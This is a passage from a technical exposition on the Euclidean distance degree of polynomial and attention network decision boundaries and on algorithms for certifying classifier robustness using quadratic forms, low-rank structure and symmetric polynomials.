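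(5λ − 1)^2 (20λ^2 + 4λ − 1).

The double root λ = 1/5 belongs to the point (−4/5, 2/5), and the nearest boundary point has λ ≈ 0.145.

### Deeper networks

If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, depth brings no relief. For generic weights the ED degree then equals the upper bound for degree D = d^s. To prove this, Alexandr and colleagues choose weights that send each input through its own chain of units, which turns the boundary into

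a1·x1^D + … + an·xn^D = C.

This boundary reaches the bound for generic constants. Generic weights give the largest ED degree possible for the architecture, so they reach the bound too.

The opposite case is a network whose first hidden layer has at least n units and whose later hidden layers have one unit each. The first layer produces a polynomial P(x) of degree d, and the remaining layers apply a polynomial in one variable to it. The boundary is therefore a union of d^(s−1) sets of the form P(x) = constant, and the ED degree is

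D(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1)).

With two inputs, squared activations and hidden layers of widths 2, 1 and 1, this gives 16, compared with 64 for a generic curve of degree 8. Some of the constants may not be real. The corresponding sets then contain no real inputs, but their critical points still add to the count.

No formula is known for widths between these extremes. Alexandr and colleagues computed several cases numerically. The table compares them with the two formulas.

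| Inputs | Hidden widths | Activation degree | Later layers of width 1 | Computed ED degree | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 24 | 328 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 63 | 333 | 657 |

With four inputs, removing one of the three units in the second layer halves the count. When the last layer is narrow, B itself often has infinitely many critical points, but these counts are still finite because those points lie off the boundary unless the output biases are equal.

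Alexandr and colleagues attribute the lower counts to dimension, because the set of polynomials such a network can compute has a small dimension relative to the space of all polynomials of the same degree. Dimension cannot be the full explanation. With four inputs, four hidden units and cubed activations, the score difference depends on at most 21 independent parameters, while a cubic in four variables has 35 coefficients. The ED degree is still 45, the maximum for a cubic. The count depends on which polynomials the architecture excludes, and the dimension alone does not determine that.

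### Weights that lower the count

Even within one architecture, special weights can have a lower ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues call the set of these weights the parameter discriminant, and they describe it completely for one hidden layer with squared activations. Let r be the number of distinct non-zero eigenvalues of A, and let M be the matrix A with an extra row and column that hold b/2 and c0. The ED degree is

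- 2r + 1 if M has rank two higher than A
- 2r if M has rank one higher than A
- 2r − 2 if M and A have the same rank.

The generic value 2n therefore requires that A and M are invertible and that A has no repeated eigenvalue. With two inputs, the exceptions are parabolas, circles and degenerate curves such as pairs of lines.

In the running example, det M is −25 times the difference between the two output biases. That difference is 1, so det M = −25. If the biases were equal, det M would be 0 and the boundary would be the pair of crossing lines mentioned earlier, −2x1 + x2 − 1 = 0 and 4x1 + 3x2 + 1 = 0. The only candidates would then be the feet of the perpendiculars from (−2, 0) to these lines, at distances 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 and 7/5. The radius would be the smaller distance, 3/√5, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to find.

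Alexandr and colleagues suggest training networks towards such weights by adding a multiple of (det M)^2 to the loss. They tried this on XOR data, where the class depends on whether the two inputs have the same sign. With a multiplier of 0.1, the boundary moved towards the pair of lines x1x2 = 0, which has ED degree 2 instead of 4.

This experiment favours the method in two ways. XOR has a natural solution with the desired shape, and with two inputs, reducing the count from 2n to 2n − 2 halves it. With 784 inputs, the same penalty would reduce the count from 1,568 to 1,566. Making eigenvalues equal or zero would reduce it much more.

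The penalty also has to reach zero exactly. A hyperbola arbitrarily close to a pair of lines still has ED degree 4, and gradient descent on floating-point weights usually ends near a special set rather than on it. One would have to round the weights onto the discriminant after training and check that the network still works.

### Attention layers

Alexandr and colleagues also counted critical points for an attention layer. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, describe the layer, which replaces the softmax of ordinary attention with the identity. Its input is a matrix X with one column per token, and its output is

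V X (X^T A X).

The matrix A determines how strongly tokens interact, and V transforms their contents. Every output is a cubic polynomial in the entries of X. A final affine map produces two scores, so the decision boundary is also cubic.

With ten input variables, a generic cubic has ED degree 3,069. The attention boundaries had ED degrees between 7 and 1,155, depending mainly on how the ten variables were divided into tokens and on the ranks of the matrices. The table shows some of the results.

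| Tokens | Numbers per token | Rows of V | Maximum rank of A | ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 117 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 255 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 481 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1,155 |

Symmetry explains the value 7. If each token is a single number, the boundary has the form |x|^2 (w·x) = constant, where w is a fixed vector. This set is symmetric around the direction of w, so every critical point lies in the plane that contains w and the input. The problem therefore reduces to one about a cubic curve in a plane, whatever the number of tokens. With a single token and both ranks equal to 1, B is a product of three linear functions plus a constant, so it depends on only three linear combinations of the inputs.

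Missing terms may also lower the count when there are many tokens, because attention then cannot produce every cubic monomial. By the counting formula in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, five tokens of two numbers each allow 140 of the 220 cubic monomials in ten variables. Two tokens of five numbers each allow all 220, so the reduction from 3,069 to 1,155 must come from relations between the coefficients. Nobody has derived the attention counts from these relations in general.

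Alexandr and colleagues computed the counts numerically. Following 3,069 paths would have been unreliable because most of them diverge to infinity for these boundaries. They instead chose a random point and multiplier, then an output bias and an input that make that point critical. They followed this solution around closed loops in the space of weights and inputs. A loop can end at a different solution of the original system, and they stopped when further loops found nothing new. This stopping rule is a heuristic, so the search may miss solutions. Huang and Rodriguez (2026) similarly warn in *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* that their software's numerical methods can underestimate the ED degree when paths fail.

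### How many critical points are real

The nearest input with another class must be a real critical point. Draisma and colleagues state that for most sets and most data points, the number of real critical points is far smaller than the ED degree. The difference is small for simple curves. Huang and Rodriguez cite an experiment in which an ellipse averaged about 3.05 real critical points, out of a possible four, over 100,000 random data points. For an attention boundary with four inputs and ED degree 17, Alexandr and colleagues sampled 15,000 inputs on each of several plane slices and found at most nine real critical points.

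They also proved a result for random networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed weights and a width that tends to infinity. With one input, the critical points are simply the points where the two scores tie, and the expected number of real ones is exactly

d/√(2d − 1).

The expected number of real critical points is about 1.15 for activation degree d = 2 and 2.29 for d = 10, whereas the complex count is d. With n inputs, the expected number is at most a constant times d^(n/2), while the complex count (the ED degree) grows like d^n. The expected real count therefore grows no faster than roughly the square root of the ED degree as d increases.

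The constant depends on n in an unspecified way, so the theorem does not show what happens when d = 2 and the number of inputs grows. It also does not cover trained or deep networks. A small number of real points does not make homotopy continuation faster, since the paths that lead to them cannot be identified in advance.

### The count and the running time

*Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties* (Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang, 2019) calls the ED degree a good indicator of the time needed to solve a nearest-point problem exactly. The benchmark of Alexandr and colleagues is a small test of this. They trained networks with eight input variables, two classes and one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units, and computed the radius at 160 input points. The table compares the average times with the counts from their formula.

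| Hidden units | Activation degree | ED degree | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.045–0.055 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 0.033–0.034 |
| 6 | 3 | 189 | 5.4–5.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 765 | 4.5–4.6 |

Raising the activation degree increases both the number of critical points and the running time. But for cubed activations, the wider network has four times as many critical points and takes less time. This is probably because the solver's starting paths are set by the degree and the number of inputs, which are the same for both widths. More of these paths then diverge to infinity in the narrower network, and the solver spends time on them too, so a low ED degree saves time only if the algorithm exploits the structure behind it.

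The benchmark also tested whether the answers were correct. For half of the inputs, Alexandr and colleagues had trained the network to change its prediction at a chosen point just inside the ball. The program found a violation in all 80 cases. Of the other 80 inputs, it certified 46 as robust, but there was no independent answer to compare with.

A high ED degree does not prove that a problem is hard either. Draisma and colleagues show that finding the nearest matrix of rank at most r to a given s × s matrix has an ED degree equal to the binomial coefficient "s choose r", which is about 10^29 for s = 100 and r = 50. Yet a laptop can find that matrix in a fraction of a second using the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation.

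Networks with one squared layer allow a similar shortcut. In the running example, the nearest boundary point has λ ≈ 0.145, and for this λ the function

|y − ξ|^2/2 − λB(y)

is convex in y. The Lagrange condition makes the candidate its minimum. On the boundary B is zero, so no boundary point can be closer to ξ, and there is no need to compute the other candidates.

Another limitation is that the ED degree of a boundary piece cannot be used to compare ReLU networks with polynomial ones. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, each with ED degree 1, and the difficulty lies in the number of pieces, as Alexandr and colleagues point out.

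Finally, the count does not reflect how many digits the numbers have. Changing the weight 3 in the running example to 3.000000001 leaves the ED degree at 4, but the new weight's square has 19 digits, and exact elimination multiplies such numbers repeatedly. The experiments do not show how much this matters, because they used floating-point arithmetic and networks with at most ten inputs.

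## Networks whose inputs enter through a few quadratic forms

The bounds so far grow exponentially with the number of inputs, except for networks with one squared layer. That exception belongs to a larger class. If a network uses its inputs only through k quadratic forms, then k can replace the number of inputs in the exponent of the running time. (In this section a quadratic form may also have linear and constant terms, which an extra input fixed at 1 absorbs.)

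### One form on a ball

A network with one squared or bilinear layer has a quadratic score difference B, however many hidden units it has. To decide whether it keeps its class on the ball of radius r around an input ξ, write x = ξ + u and expand:

B(ξ + u) = u^T A u + 2g^T u + B(ξ).

If B takes its largest value on the ball at a point u* of the sphere |u| = r, Lagrange's condition is (μI − A)u* = g for some number μ. Completing the square then gives, for every u,

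B(ξ + u) = B(ξ + u*) − μ(r^2 − |u|^2) − (u − u*)^T (μI − A)(u − u*).

If μ ≥ 0 and μI − A has no negative eigenvalue, then neither of the last two terms can raise the value inside the ball, so u* is a maximum. Conversely, every maximum on the sphere satisfies both conditions. If μI − A had a negative eigenvalue, some line through u* would meet the sphere again at a point where B is larger. So of up to 2n candidates, only those with μ at least as large as every eigenvalue of A matter.

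In coordinates along the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues λ1, …, λn, the condition |u*| = r becomes one equation in one unknown:

g1^2/(μ − λ1)^2 + … + gn^2/(μ − λn)^2 = r^2.

The left side normally falls from infinity to zero as μ increases from the largest eigenvalue of A to infinity, so it equals r^2 exactly once and bisection finds the solution. If A has no positive eigenvalue, however, the maximum may lie inside the ball, with μ = 0. If g has no component along the eigenvectors of the largest eigenvalue, μ may equal that eigenvalue.

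For the unit disc around (−2, 0) in the running example, A has eigenvalues of about 3.09 and −8.09, and g = (13, 1). The solution is μ = 5 with u* = (1, 0), where B = −2. The identity becomes

−2 − B = 5(1 − u1^2 − u2^2) + 12(u1 − 1)^2 + (u1 + u2 − 1)^2 + u2^2.

Every term on the right is nonnegative on the disc, so B is at most −2 there. Anyone can check this proof by multiplying out.

The S-lemma guarantees that such a proof always exists. Let f and q be quadratic polynomials, with q positive at some point. Then f ≥ 0 wherever q ≥ 0 if and only if there is a number μ ≥ 0 for which f − μq ≥ 0 everywhere. Here q is r^2 − |u|^2. Minimising a quadratic function on a ball is known in optimisation as the trust-region subproblem. *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) describes it as well solved in both theory and implementation.

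An approximate μ is enough to prove that B is negative. In the example, every whole number μ from 4 to 11 makes −B − μ(1 − |u|^2) positive everywhere. A program can therefore find μ in floating-point arithmetic, round it to a fraction and use exact elimination to check that a symmetric matrix with n + 1 rows has no negative eigenvalue. With 784 inputs, the check takes about 80 million multiplications for each rival class, although the fractions grow longer as the elimination proceeds. The general bound of Elliott and colleagues exceeded 10^34 operations for the same problem. The program may need an irrational μ only when the largest value of B is exactly zero.

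### Deeper networks with a narrow layer

Now suppose that later layers use only B. A ball is connected, so B takes every value between its minimum and maximum on the ball. On the unit disc around (−2, 0), these values run from about −54.2 to −2. If the later layers compute B^2 + 60B = B(B + 60), the new score difference is negative for −60 < B < 0, so it is negative on the whole disc. For any other polynomial in B, Sturm's method determines the sign on the interval. Adding layers after the narrow one therefore only raises the degree of a polynomial in one variable.

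More generally, let the score difference be p(Q1(x), …, Qk(x)), where each Qj is a quadratic form and p is a polynomial of degree d. A bilinear layer of any width has this structure if a linear map reduces its output to k numbers before the next layer. The k forms map the ball to a set in k-dimensional space, and we need to find the sign of p on that set. For k > 1, the set is no longer an interval and is harder to compute.

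A ball constraint adds one form, |x − ξ|^2. Squares of extra variables can turn the inequalities into equations, so a counterexample to robustness solves

p(Q(x)) = s^2 and |x − ξ|^2 + t^2 = r^2.

Both s^2 and |x − ξ|^2 + t^2 are quadratic, so there are k + 2 forms in n + 2 variables. Adding the squares of the two equations gives a single equation of the original type. *The Pure-State Consistency of Local Density Matrices Problem* (Kamminga and Rudolph, 2024) uses the same method for a question in quantum physics, where the number of variables is exponential in the number of particles but the number of forms stays small.

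### From Barvinok to Grigoriev and Pasechnik

In 1993 Alexander Barvinok gave an algorithm that decides whether k quadratic equations in n variables have a common real solution, in polynomial time for each fixed k. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* gives its running time as n^(O(k)), while Grigoriev and Pasechnik, in *Polynomial-Time Computing over Quadratic Maps I*, give n^(O(k^2)) for equations without linear or constant terms. The algorithm does not produce a solution when one exists.

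Bienstock used Barvinok's algorithm to minimise a quadratic function under a fixed number of quadratic inequalities, at least one of which must define an ellipsoid. This would cover the question of whether a ball contains a point where a network with one squared layer and its pruned version predict different classes. Bienstock's method allows each constraint to be violated by a small ε, and its running time grows polynomially with log(1/ε). Bienstock left open whether a sufficiently small ε could settle the exact question in polynomial time.

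Grigoriev and Pasechnik's algorithm is exact and allows any polynomial p. It finds a point in every component of the set p(Q(x)) = 0 with (dn)^(O(k)) arithmetic operations. Like other critical-point methods, it looks for points where x1 is stationary. Let pj be the derivative of p with respect to its j-th argument. By the chain rule, the vector

p1(Q(x))∇Q1(x) + … + pk(Q(x))∇Qk(x)

must be zero in every coordinate except the first. Each gradient ∇Qj is linear in x, because Qj is quadratic. If one treats the k values Y = Q(x) as new variables, the conditions become a linear system

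Φ(Y)x = b(Y)

with n − 1 equations. When Φ(Y) has rank at least n − k, one can solve for all but at most k coordinates of x. Substituting the result into Y = Q(x) and p(Y) = 0 leaves a system in at most 2k variables: the k values Y and the coordinates that are still free. A standard singly exponential algorithm then has 2k in its exponent instead of n. The degrees rise to a multiple of nd, since Cramer's rule expresses the solved coordinates through determinants.

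The coordinates we can solve for depend on Y, so the algorithm tries every square submatrix of Φ that might be invertible. Each submatrix gives one piece of the set of critical points, and there are n^(O(k)) pieces.

The rank condition may fail for the original forms. Grigoriev and Pasechnik therefore add to the j-th form an infinitesimal multiple of

1^j·x1^2 + 2^j·x2^2 + … + n^j·xn^2.

In any combination of k such sums, the coefficient of xi^2 is q(i) for a polynomial q with at most k terms. Such a polynomial has at most k − 1 positive roots, so at most k − 1 of the coefficients are zero and the rank stays high. Two more infinitesimals make the set bounded and smooth. At the end, the algorithm computes the limits of its solutions as the infinitesimals for rank and smoothness go to zero, and replaces the one for boundedness with a sufficiently small positive fraction.

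The method also shows that the set p(Q(x)) = 0 has at most (dn)^(O(k)) components. The number of pieces in a decision boundary behind a narrow layer therefore cannot grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### What the exponent hides

The number of pieces alone makes the algorithm impractical for images. With three forms, the construction has 198,570 pieces for 20 variables and about 2.4 × 10^13 for 784. For 784 variables, each piece is a system in up to six variables whose coefficients involve determinants of matrices with at least 781 rows. Many pieces overlap or coincide, but the algorithm as described still visits them all.

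The algorithm appears to have no published implementation. Kamminga and Rudolph reworked it to run on many processors in parallel, and they replaced the limit computation with a first-order formula that an existing decision procedure can handle. They aimed to classify the problem's complexity, and they report no running times. They also note that the proof of a companion theorem, on computing exact minima over such sets, was not yet available. They prove an approximate version for bounded sets instead.

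Gröbner bases are more practical when p is itself quadratic, as it is for a second bilinear layer. If we treat the k intermediate values y1, …, yk as extra variables, the nearest boundary point minimises a quadratic function subject to k + 1 quadratic equations, yj = Qj(x) and p(y) = 0, in n + k variables. If there are finitely many critical points, the formula of Nie and Ranestad bounds their number by 2^(k+1) times the binomial coefficient "n + k choose k + 1". The table compares this bound with the one for a general polynomial of degree 4.

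| Inputs | General degree 4 | Two forms | Three forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118,096 | 1,760 | 11,440 |
| 20 | 6,973,568,800 | 12,320 | 141,680 |
| 784 | a 375-digit number | 644,981,120 | about 2.5 × 10^11 |

Faugère, Safey El Din and Spaenlehauer proved in *Critical Points and Gröbner Bases* (2012) that, for generic quadratic equations, the complexity of such a computation is polynomial in the number of variables and exponential in the number of equations. *On the Complexity of Computing Critical Points with Gröbner Bases* gives a similar bound, n^(O(p)) for p equations in n variables, when the function to minimise is also quadratic. The equations yj = Qj(x) are not generic, because yj appears only linearly, so neither theorem applies directly to a network.

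In experiments, Faugère and colleagues could handle random systems of three quadratic equations in up to 21 variables, which have at most 1,520 critical points. Measured by critical points, a network with ten inputs and two forms is about as large as the largest of these problems. They timed their computations in arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers cannot grow, so the same computation would take longer with a network's actual weights.

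### Why a box is harder than a ball

The condition −1 ≤ xi ≤ 1 is equivalent to the quadratic inequality xi^2 ≤ 1. A box in n dimensions therefore adds n quadratic forms, so the exponent again depends on n.

No better algorithm is likely to avoid this, even for one squared layer. Given positive whole numbers a1, …, an, consider the score difference

B = x1^2 + … + xn^2 − (a1x1 + … + anxn)^2 − n.

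On the box, B is never positive. It is zero only if every xi is 1 or −1 and a1x1 + … + anxn = 0, so the signs split the numbers a1, …, an into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the input (1, 1, −1) gives such a split. Deciding whether a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so an algorithm that decided "B < 0 on the box" in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. If the box is replaced by a ball, the S-lemma settles the same question for this network.

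One can still look for a proof that uses a separate multiplier μi ≥ 0 for each input and writes −B as the sum of the terms μi(1 − xi^2) and a quadratic polynomial that is positive everywhere. Some true claims have no such proof. For example, the numbers 1, 1 and 1 have no equal split, and the largest value of B on the box is −1, but the best choice of multipliers proves only that B ≤ 0.

Another option is to certify the smallest ball containing the box. Its radius is √n times half the side of the box (28 times for 784 inputs), so many networks that assign one class to the whole box will fail to do so on the ball.

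The number of forms also matters when the inputs aren't restricted to a box. The earlier network with at least 2^n separate decision regions has n units in its second squared layer, so it uses n forms. Deciding whether one equation of degree 4 has a real solution is NP-hard in general, so a bound that is polynomial in n has to depend on that layer being narrow.

### The spectra of trained bilinear layers

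Trained networks rarely have a layer of only two or three units, but they may be close to networks that do. For a chosen output of a bilinear layer, such as the score of one digit, Pearce and colleagues compute the symmetric matrix of the quadratic form and find its eigenvectors vi and eigenvalues λi, so that the output is a sum of terms λi(vi·x)^2. In image classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all but a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were negligible. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Adding more noise to the training images gave spectra of lower rank.

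They also trained a classifier to recognise whether an image resembled a particular target image or its negative. The difference between its two scores had one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero.

A single bilinear layer gives one quadratic form whatever its rank, so the S-lemma applies without dropping any terms. A low rank mainly reduces the number of variables. With two layers, the spectrum of the second layer matters more, because each of its eigenvectors contributes the square of one quadratic form in the inputs. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer MNIST model into these terms. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. If these two terms were enough, each digit's score would depend on two forms, and the difference between two digits' scores would depend on four, or five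 with a ball constraint.

Deeper networks may not have this structure. The same paper notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors in a full decomposition grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Dropping small eigenvalues safely

Applying a certificate for the truncated network to the original requires a bound on the truncation error at every point of the ball. High accuracy after truncation does not provide this bound, because accuracy is an average over test images. In the earlier paper, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced this average by less than 1%.

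For one layer, we can easily find such a bound by expanding B around ξ, keeping the linear and constant terms exactly, and dropping only the part of u^T A u that belongs to eigenvalues of absolute value at most σ. The eigenvectors are orthogonal, so the error on the ball is at most σr^2, no matter how many terms we drop. If the truncated score difference stays below −σr^2 on the ball, the original stays below zero there.

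In the running example, we can try dropping the eigenvalue 3.09. On the disc of radius 1/2, the truncated score difference is at most about −8.98 and the error is at most 0.78, so the certificate also holds for the full network. On the unit disc, the truncated maximum is about −2.01 and the error bound is 3.09, which is too large for the certificate to hold, even though the claim is true there.

With two bilinear layers, let h be the output of the first, with weight matrices W and V, and suppose that one drops second-layer eigenvalues of absolute value at most σ. The error is then at most σ|h|^2. Since |h| ≤ |Wx|·|Vx|, this is at most

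σ·w^2·v^2·|x|^4,

where w and v are upper bounds on the largest singular values of W and V. The error bound depends on x only through |x|^2, which is one more quadratic form. One can therefore add it to the truncated polynomial and certify that the sum is negative, at the price of one extra form. If that attempt fails, the original network may still be robust. A counterexample to the truncated claim has to be run through the original network before it counts.

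Computed eigenvectors contain rounding errors, but the argument does not need exact ones. Any symmetric matrix A' with rational entries can replace the truncated matrix if exact elimination confirms that neither σI − (A − A') nor σI + (A − A') has a negative eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show how often the margins of trained networks exceed such bounds.

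## Other structure that reduces the number of variables

A polynomial in many inputs can sometimes be written in far fewer variables after an exact linear change of coordinates. Its effective dimension is the fewest variables that such a change can leave. If the region in the claim is also simple in the new coordinates, the bounds that grow exponentially with the number of inputs n apply with the effective dimension in place of n.

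Carlini's *Reducing the number of variables of a polynomial* gives an extreme example, a cubic in four variables with 35 terms that equals u^3 + 5u^2 − u + 3, where u = x1 + x2 − 2x3 − 3x4. Its effective dimension is 1, so Sturm's method is enough to find its sign everywhere.

The effective dimension is determined by the directions in which the polynomial f never changes. A vector a is such a direction exactly when the combination a1·∂f/∂x1 + … + an·∂f/∂xn is the zero polynomial, so the effective dimension is the number of linearly independent partial derivatives. In the running example, the partial derivatives are −16x1 − 2x2 − 6 and −2x1 + 6x2 − 2. They are not multiples of each other, so the effective dimension is 2.

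Backpropagation gives the gradient at n random inputs without expanding the polynomial, and with high probability the rank of the matrix of these gradients is the effective dimension. *Tensor Reconstruction Beyond Constant Rank* (2022) describes a randomised algorithm that also finds the new coordinates from evaluations alone, in time polynomial in n, the degree and the length of a program for f.

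Carlini notes that a polynomial usually needs all its variables. A reduction therefore has to come from the network's architecture or from unusual weights.

### A first layer of low rank

If the weight matrix of the first layer has rank r, the network depends on only r linear combinations of its inputs. The rank is at most the number of first-layer units, which is why the formula for one hidden layer contains min(n, h). For a bilinear layer, r is the rank of its two matrices stacked vertically.

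Let L be a matrix whose r independent rows are these combinations, and let y = Lx. The ball of radius ρ around an input ξ projects to the set

(y − Lξ)^T (LL^T)^(−1) (y − Lξ) ≤ ρ^2.

If the rows of L are orthonormal, the projected set is a ball of the same radius in r dimensions. Otherwise it is an ellipsoid, with the advantage that its coefficients stay rational. Every point of the projected set comes from some point of the original ball, so the claim in r variables is equivalent to the original one. A network with 784 inputs, two squared layers and a first layer of rank 5 has at most 485 candidates for the largest score difference on a ball, the same bound as for a network with five inputs.

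A box is less convenient because it projects to a zonotope, which *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization* (2009) defines as the image of a cube under an affine map. According to *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019), a zonotope from n inputs in r dimensions has at most 2·C(n, r−1) facets, where C(n, r−1) is the binomial coefficient. A zonotope in general position has exactly this many, according to *Cubillages of cyclic zonotopes* (2019).

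| Rank r | Candidates on a ball (degree 4) | Facets of a projected box (784 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 1,568 |
| 3 | 53 | 613,872 |
| 4 | 161 | 160,015,968 |
| 5 | 485 | about 3.1 × 10^10 |

For a small case, take three inputs z1, z2, z3 and the hidden units

(z1 + 3z2 − z3)^2 and (3z1 + 4z2 + 2z3 + 1)^2.

With x1 = z1 + z2 + z3 and x2 = z2 − z3, these are the hidden units of the running example, so B is the same polynomial in x1 and x2 as before. Suppose we want to know whether the network keeps class c' on the cube with centre (−2, 0, 0) and side 4/5. Six of the cube's eight corners project to the vertices of a hexagon, and the other two land inside it. The hexagon has 2·C(3, 1) = 6 edges, given by

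|x2| ≤ 4/5, |x1 + x2 + 2| ≤ 6/5 and |x1 − x2 + 2| ≤ 6/5.

The only critical point of B, (−2/5, 1/5), lies outside the hexagon, so B takes its largest value on an edge. On each edge, B is a quadratic in one variable. The largest value is −8/25, at the vertex (−4/5, 0), so the claim is true.

The exact shape matters because bounding x1 and x2 separately would give a rectangle that contains the point (−4/5, 4/5), where B = 1.28, even though no input in the cube produces that point.

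With rank 2 and 784 inputs, the same method needs the interior critical points and 1,568 one-variable problems, which is easy. For any fixed rank, the number of faces grows polynomially with n. This does not conflict with the NP-hardness of boxes for one squared layer, because the polynomials in that proof generally have effective dimension n. *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices* (2016) points out that finding the vertices by projecting every corner of the cube takes exponential time, and describes an earlier method whose running time is proportional to the number of vertices of the projected cube.

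If B is a convex quadratic, its maximum over the box is attained at a vertex. *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization* (Soltanalian and Mousavi, 2026) shows that for rank 2, a single sweep through the directions of the plane finds this maximum in about n log n steps. It also shows that low rank alone does not make the problem easy when each input must be exactly 1 or −1. Maximising −(a1x1 + … + anxn)^2 over such inputs has rank one but is as hard as the partition problem. On the full box it is trivial, since x = 0 gives the maximum.

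### Symmetric networks

A polynomial is symmetric if exchanging any two of its variables leaves it unchanged. For example, x1^4 + … + xn^4 is symmetric. Its effective dimension is n, but to decide a claim about it one only needs to examine inputs with few distinct coordinates. Vlad Timofte discovered the two theorems behind this, and Riener (2010), in *On the degree and half degree principle for symmetric polynomials*, gave an elementary proof of them:

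- The degree principle: a system of symmetric equations of degree at most d has a real solution exactly if it has one with at most d distinct coordinates.
- The half-degree principle: a symmetric polynomial of degree d is nonnegative everywhere exactly if it is nonnegative at every point with at most k distinct coordinates, where k is the larger of 2 and d/2 rounded down.

The first theorem has a short proof when d ≥ 2. Let pj = x1^j + … + xn^j be the j-th power sum. A symmetric polynomial of degree d is a polynomial in p1, …, pd, so it has the same value at all points where these d sums agree. Given any solution, the set of points that share its first d power sums is bounded because p2 is fixed, so it contains a point where p_(d+1) is largest. By Lagrange's condition, every coordinate of that point is a root of the same nonzero polynomial in one variable of degree at most d, so the coordinates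 take at most d different values.

Riener and Vu show that the power sums, or other symmetric expressions, cannot be treated as new free variables, because real inputs do not produce every combination of their values. For example, let e1 = x1 + … + xn and let e2 be the sum of all products of two different variables. Then x1^2 + … + xn^2 = e1^2 − 2e2, which is negative at e1 = 0 and e2 = 1. A sum of squares of real numbers cannot be negative, so no real input has those values.

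Riener and Vu also give a version for optimisation under symmetric constraints. The number of distinct coordinates one has to allow is then the largest of 2, half the degree of the objective, and the degrees of the constraints. As an example, suppose a network with five inputs and two squared layers has the score difference

B = 1 − 5(x1^4 + x2^4 + x3^4 + x4^4 + x5^4),

and a preprocessing step scales each input so that its coordinates add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. Is B always negative on such inputs? Two distinct values are enough, so let j coordinates equal s and the other 5 − j equal t. The two constraints determine s and t up to a common change of sign. For j = 1 the fourth powers add up to 13/20, and for j = 2 they add up to 7/30. The cases j = 3 and j = 4 repeat these. The largest value of B is therefore 1 − 7/6 = −1/6, and the claim is true. The general formula for critical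 points allows up to 80 candidates for this problem.

Networks that take an unordered collection as input are symmetric by design. They can, for example, apply the same polynomial to every input, add the results and process the sum. Attention without information about positions treats all tokens alike, so a score that sums the outputs over all tokens does not depend on their order. However, each token usually consists of several numbers, which must be permuted together. Riener and Vu cite an extension of the degree principle to this kind of symmetry. An ordinary image classifier lacks both kinds of symmetry, because exchanging pixels changes the picture.

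The region in the claim must also be symmetric. A ball around ξ is symmetric only if all coordinates of ξ are equal. If ξ has m different values, one can apply the theorem to each group of equal coordinates while holding the others fixed. A network with two squared layers then needs at most 2m variables. This works well for an input of zeros and ones, where m = 2, but not when all coordinates differ. A box with the same bounds for every input is symmetric, but its individual inequalities are not, so the theorem does not apply directly. The argument with power sums still applies if the lower and upper bounds are allowed as two additional values, which gives at most d + 2 distinct coordinate values.

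Riener (2014), in *Symmetric semi-algebraic sets and non-negativity of symmetric polynomials*, notes that for a fixed degree, the complexity of deciding whether a symmetric polynomial is nonnegative grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The number of problems to solve can still be large. For 784 inputs, two squared layers lead to 393 problems in two variables, one for each way of choosing the group sizes when the coordinates are split into at most two groups. Three squared layers lead to about 3.4 million problems in four variables.

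The reduction disappears at higher degrees. *Collision Positivity for Three-Variable Symmetric Monomial Inequalities* (2026) observes that, with three variables, it does not reduce the number of variables from degree 6 on. *Collision Positivity for Symmetric Orbit-Sum Inequalities in Arbitrary Dimension* (2026) proves that two free variables are enough at every degree for one special family of symmetric polynomials, but a network's score difference will rarely belong to that family.

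For high degrees, Riener and Vu describe an algorithm that decides whether s symmetric equations with a smooth solution set have a real solution. It goes through every way the coordinates can coincide and uses one variable for each group of equal coordinates. The equations remain symmetric under exchanging groups of the same size, so the algorithm rewrites them in symmetric expressions such as e1 and e2 and computes critical points there. It uses the critical points of a random combination of power sums, because the usual choice, x1, would destroy the symmetry. Each solution then represents all its rearrangements, of which there can be up to 10! = 3,628,800 with ten groups of equal size. To reject solutions that do not come from real inputs, the algorithm finally builds the polynomial whose roots are the coordinates and counts its real roots with a variant of Sturm's method.

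For equations of degree at most d, the proven cost is, up to logarithmic factors,

d^(6s+2) · n^11 · C(n+d, n)^6 · (C(n+d, n) + C(n, s+1))

arithmetic operations. If d = n and s is fixed, this grows like c^n for a constant c, whereas a bound of the form d^n grows like n^n. But for a single equation of degree 4 in ten variables, the bound already exceeds 10^36.

### Inputs that enter only up to second order

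Even if a polynomial needs all its variables, most of them may enter in a simple way. For example, if a network passes k inputs through several squared layers and adds a quadratic form in all n inputs to the score, the partial derivatives with respect to those k inputs have degree D − 1, and the other partial derivatives have degree 1.

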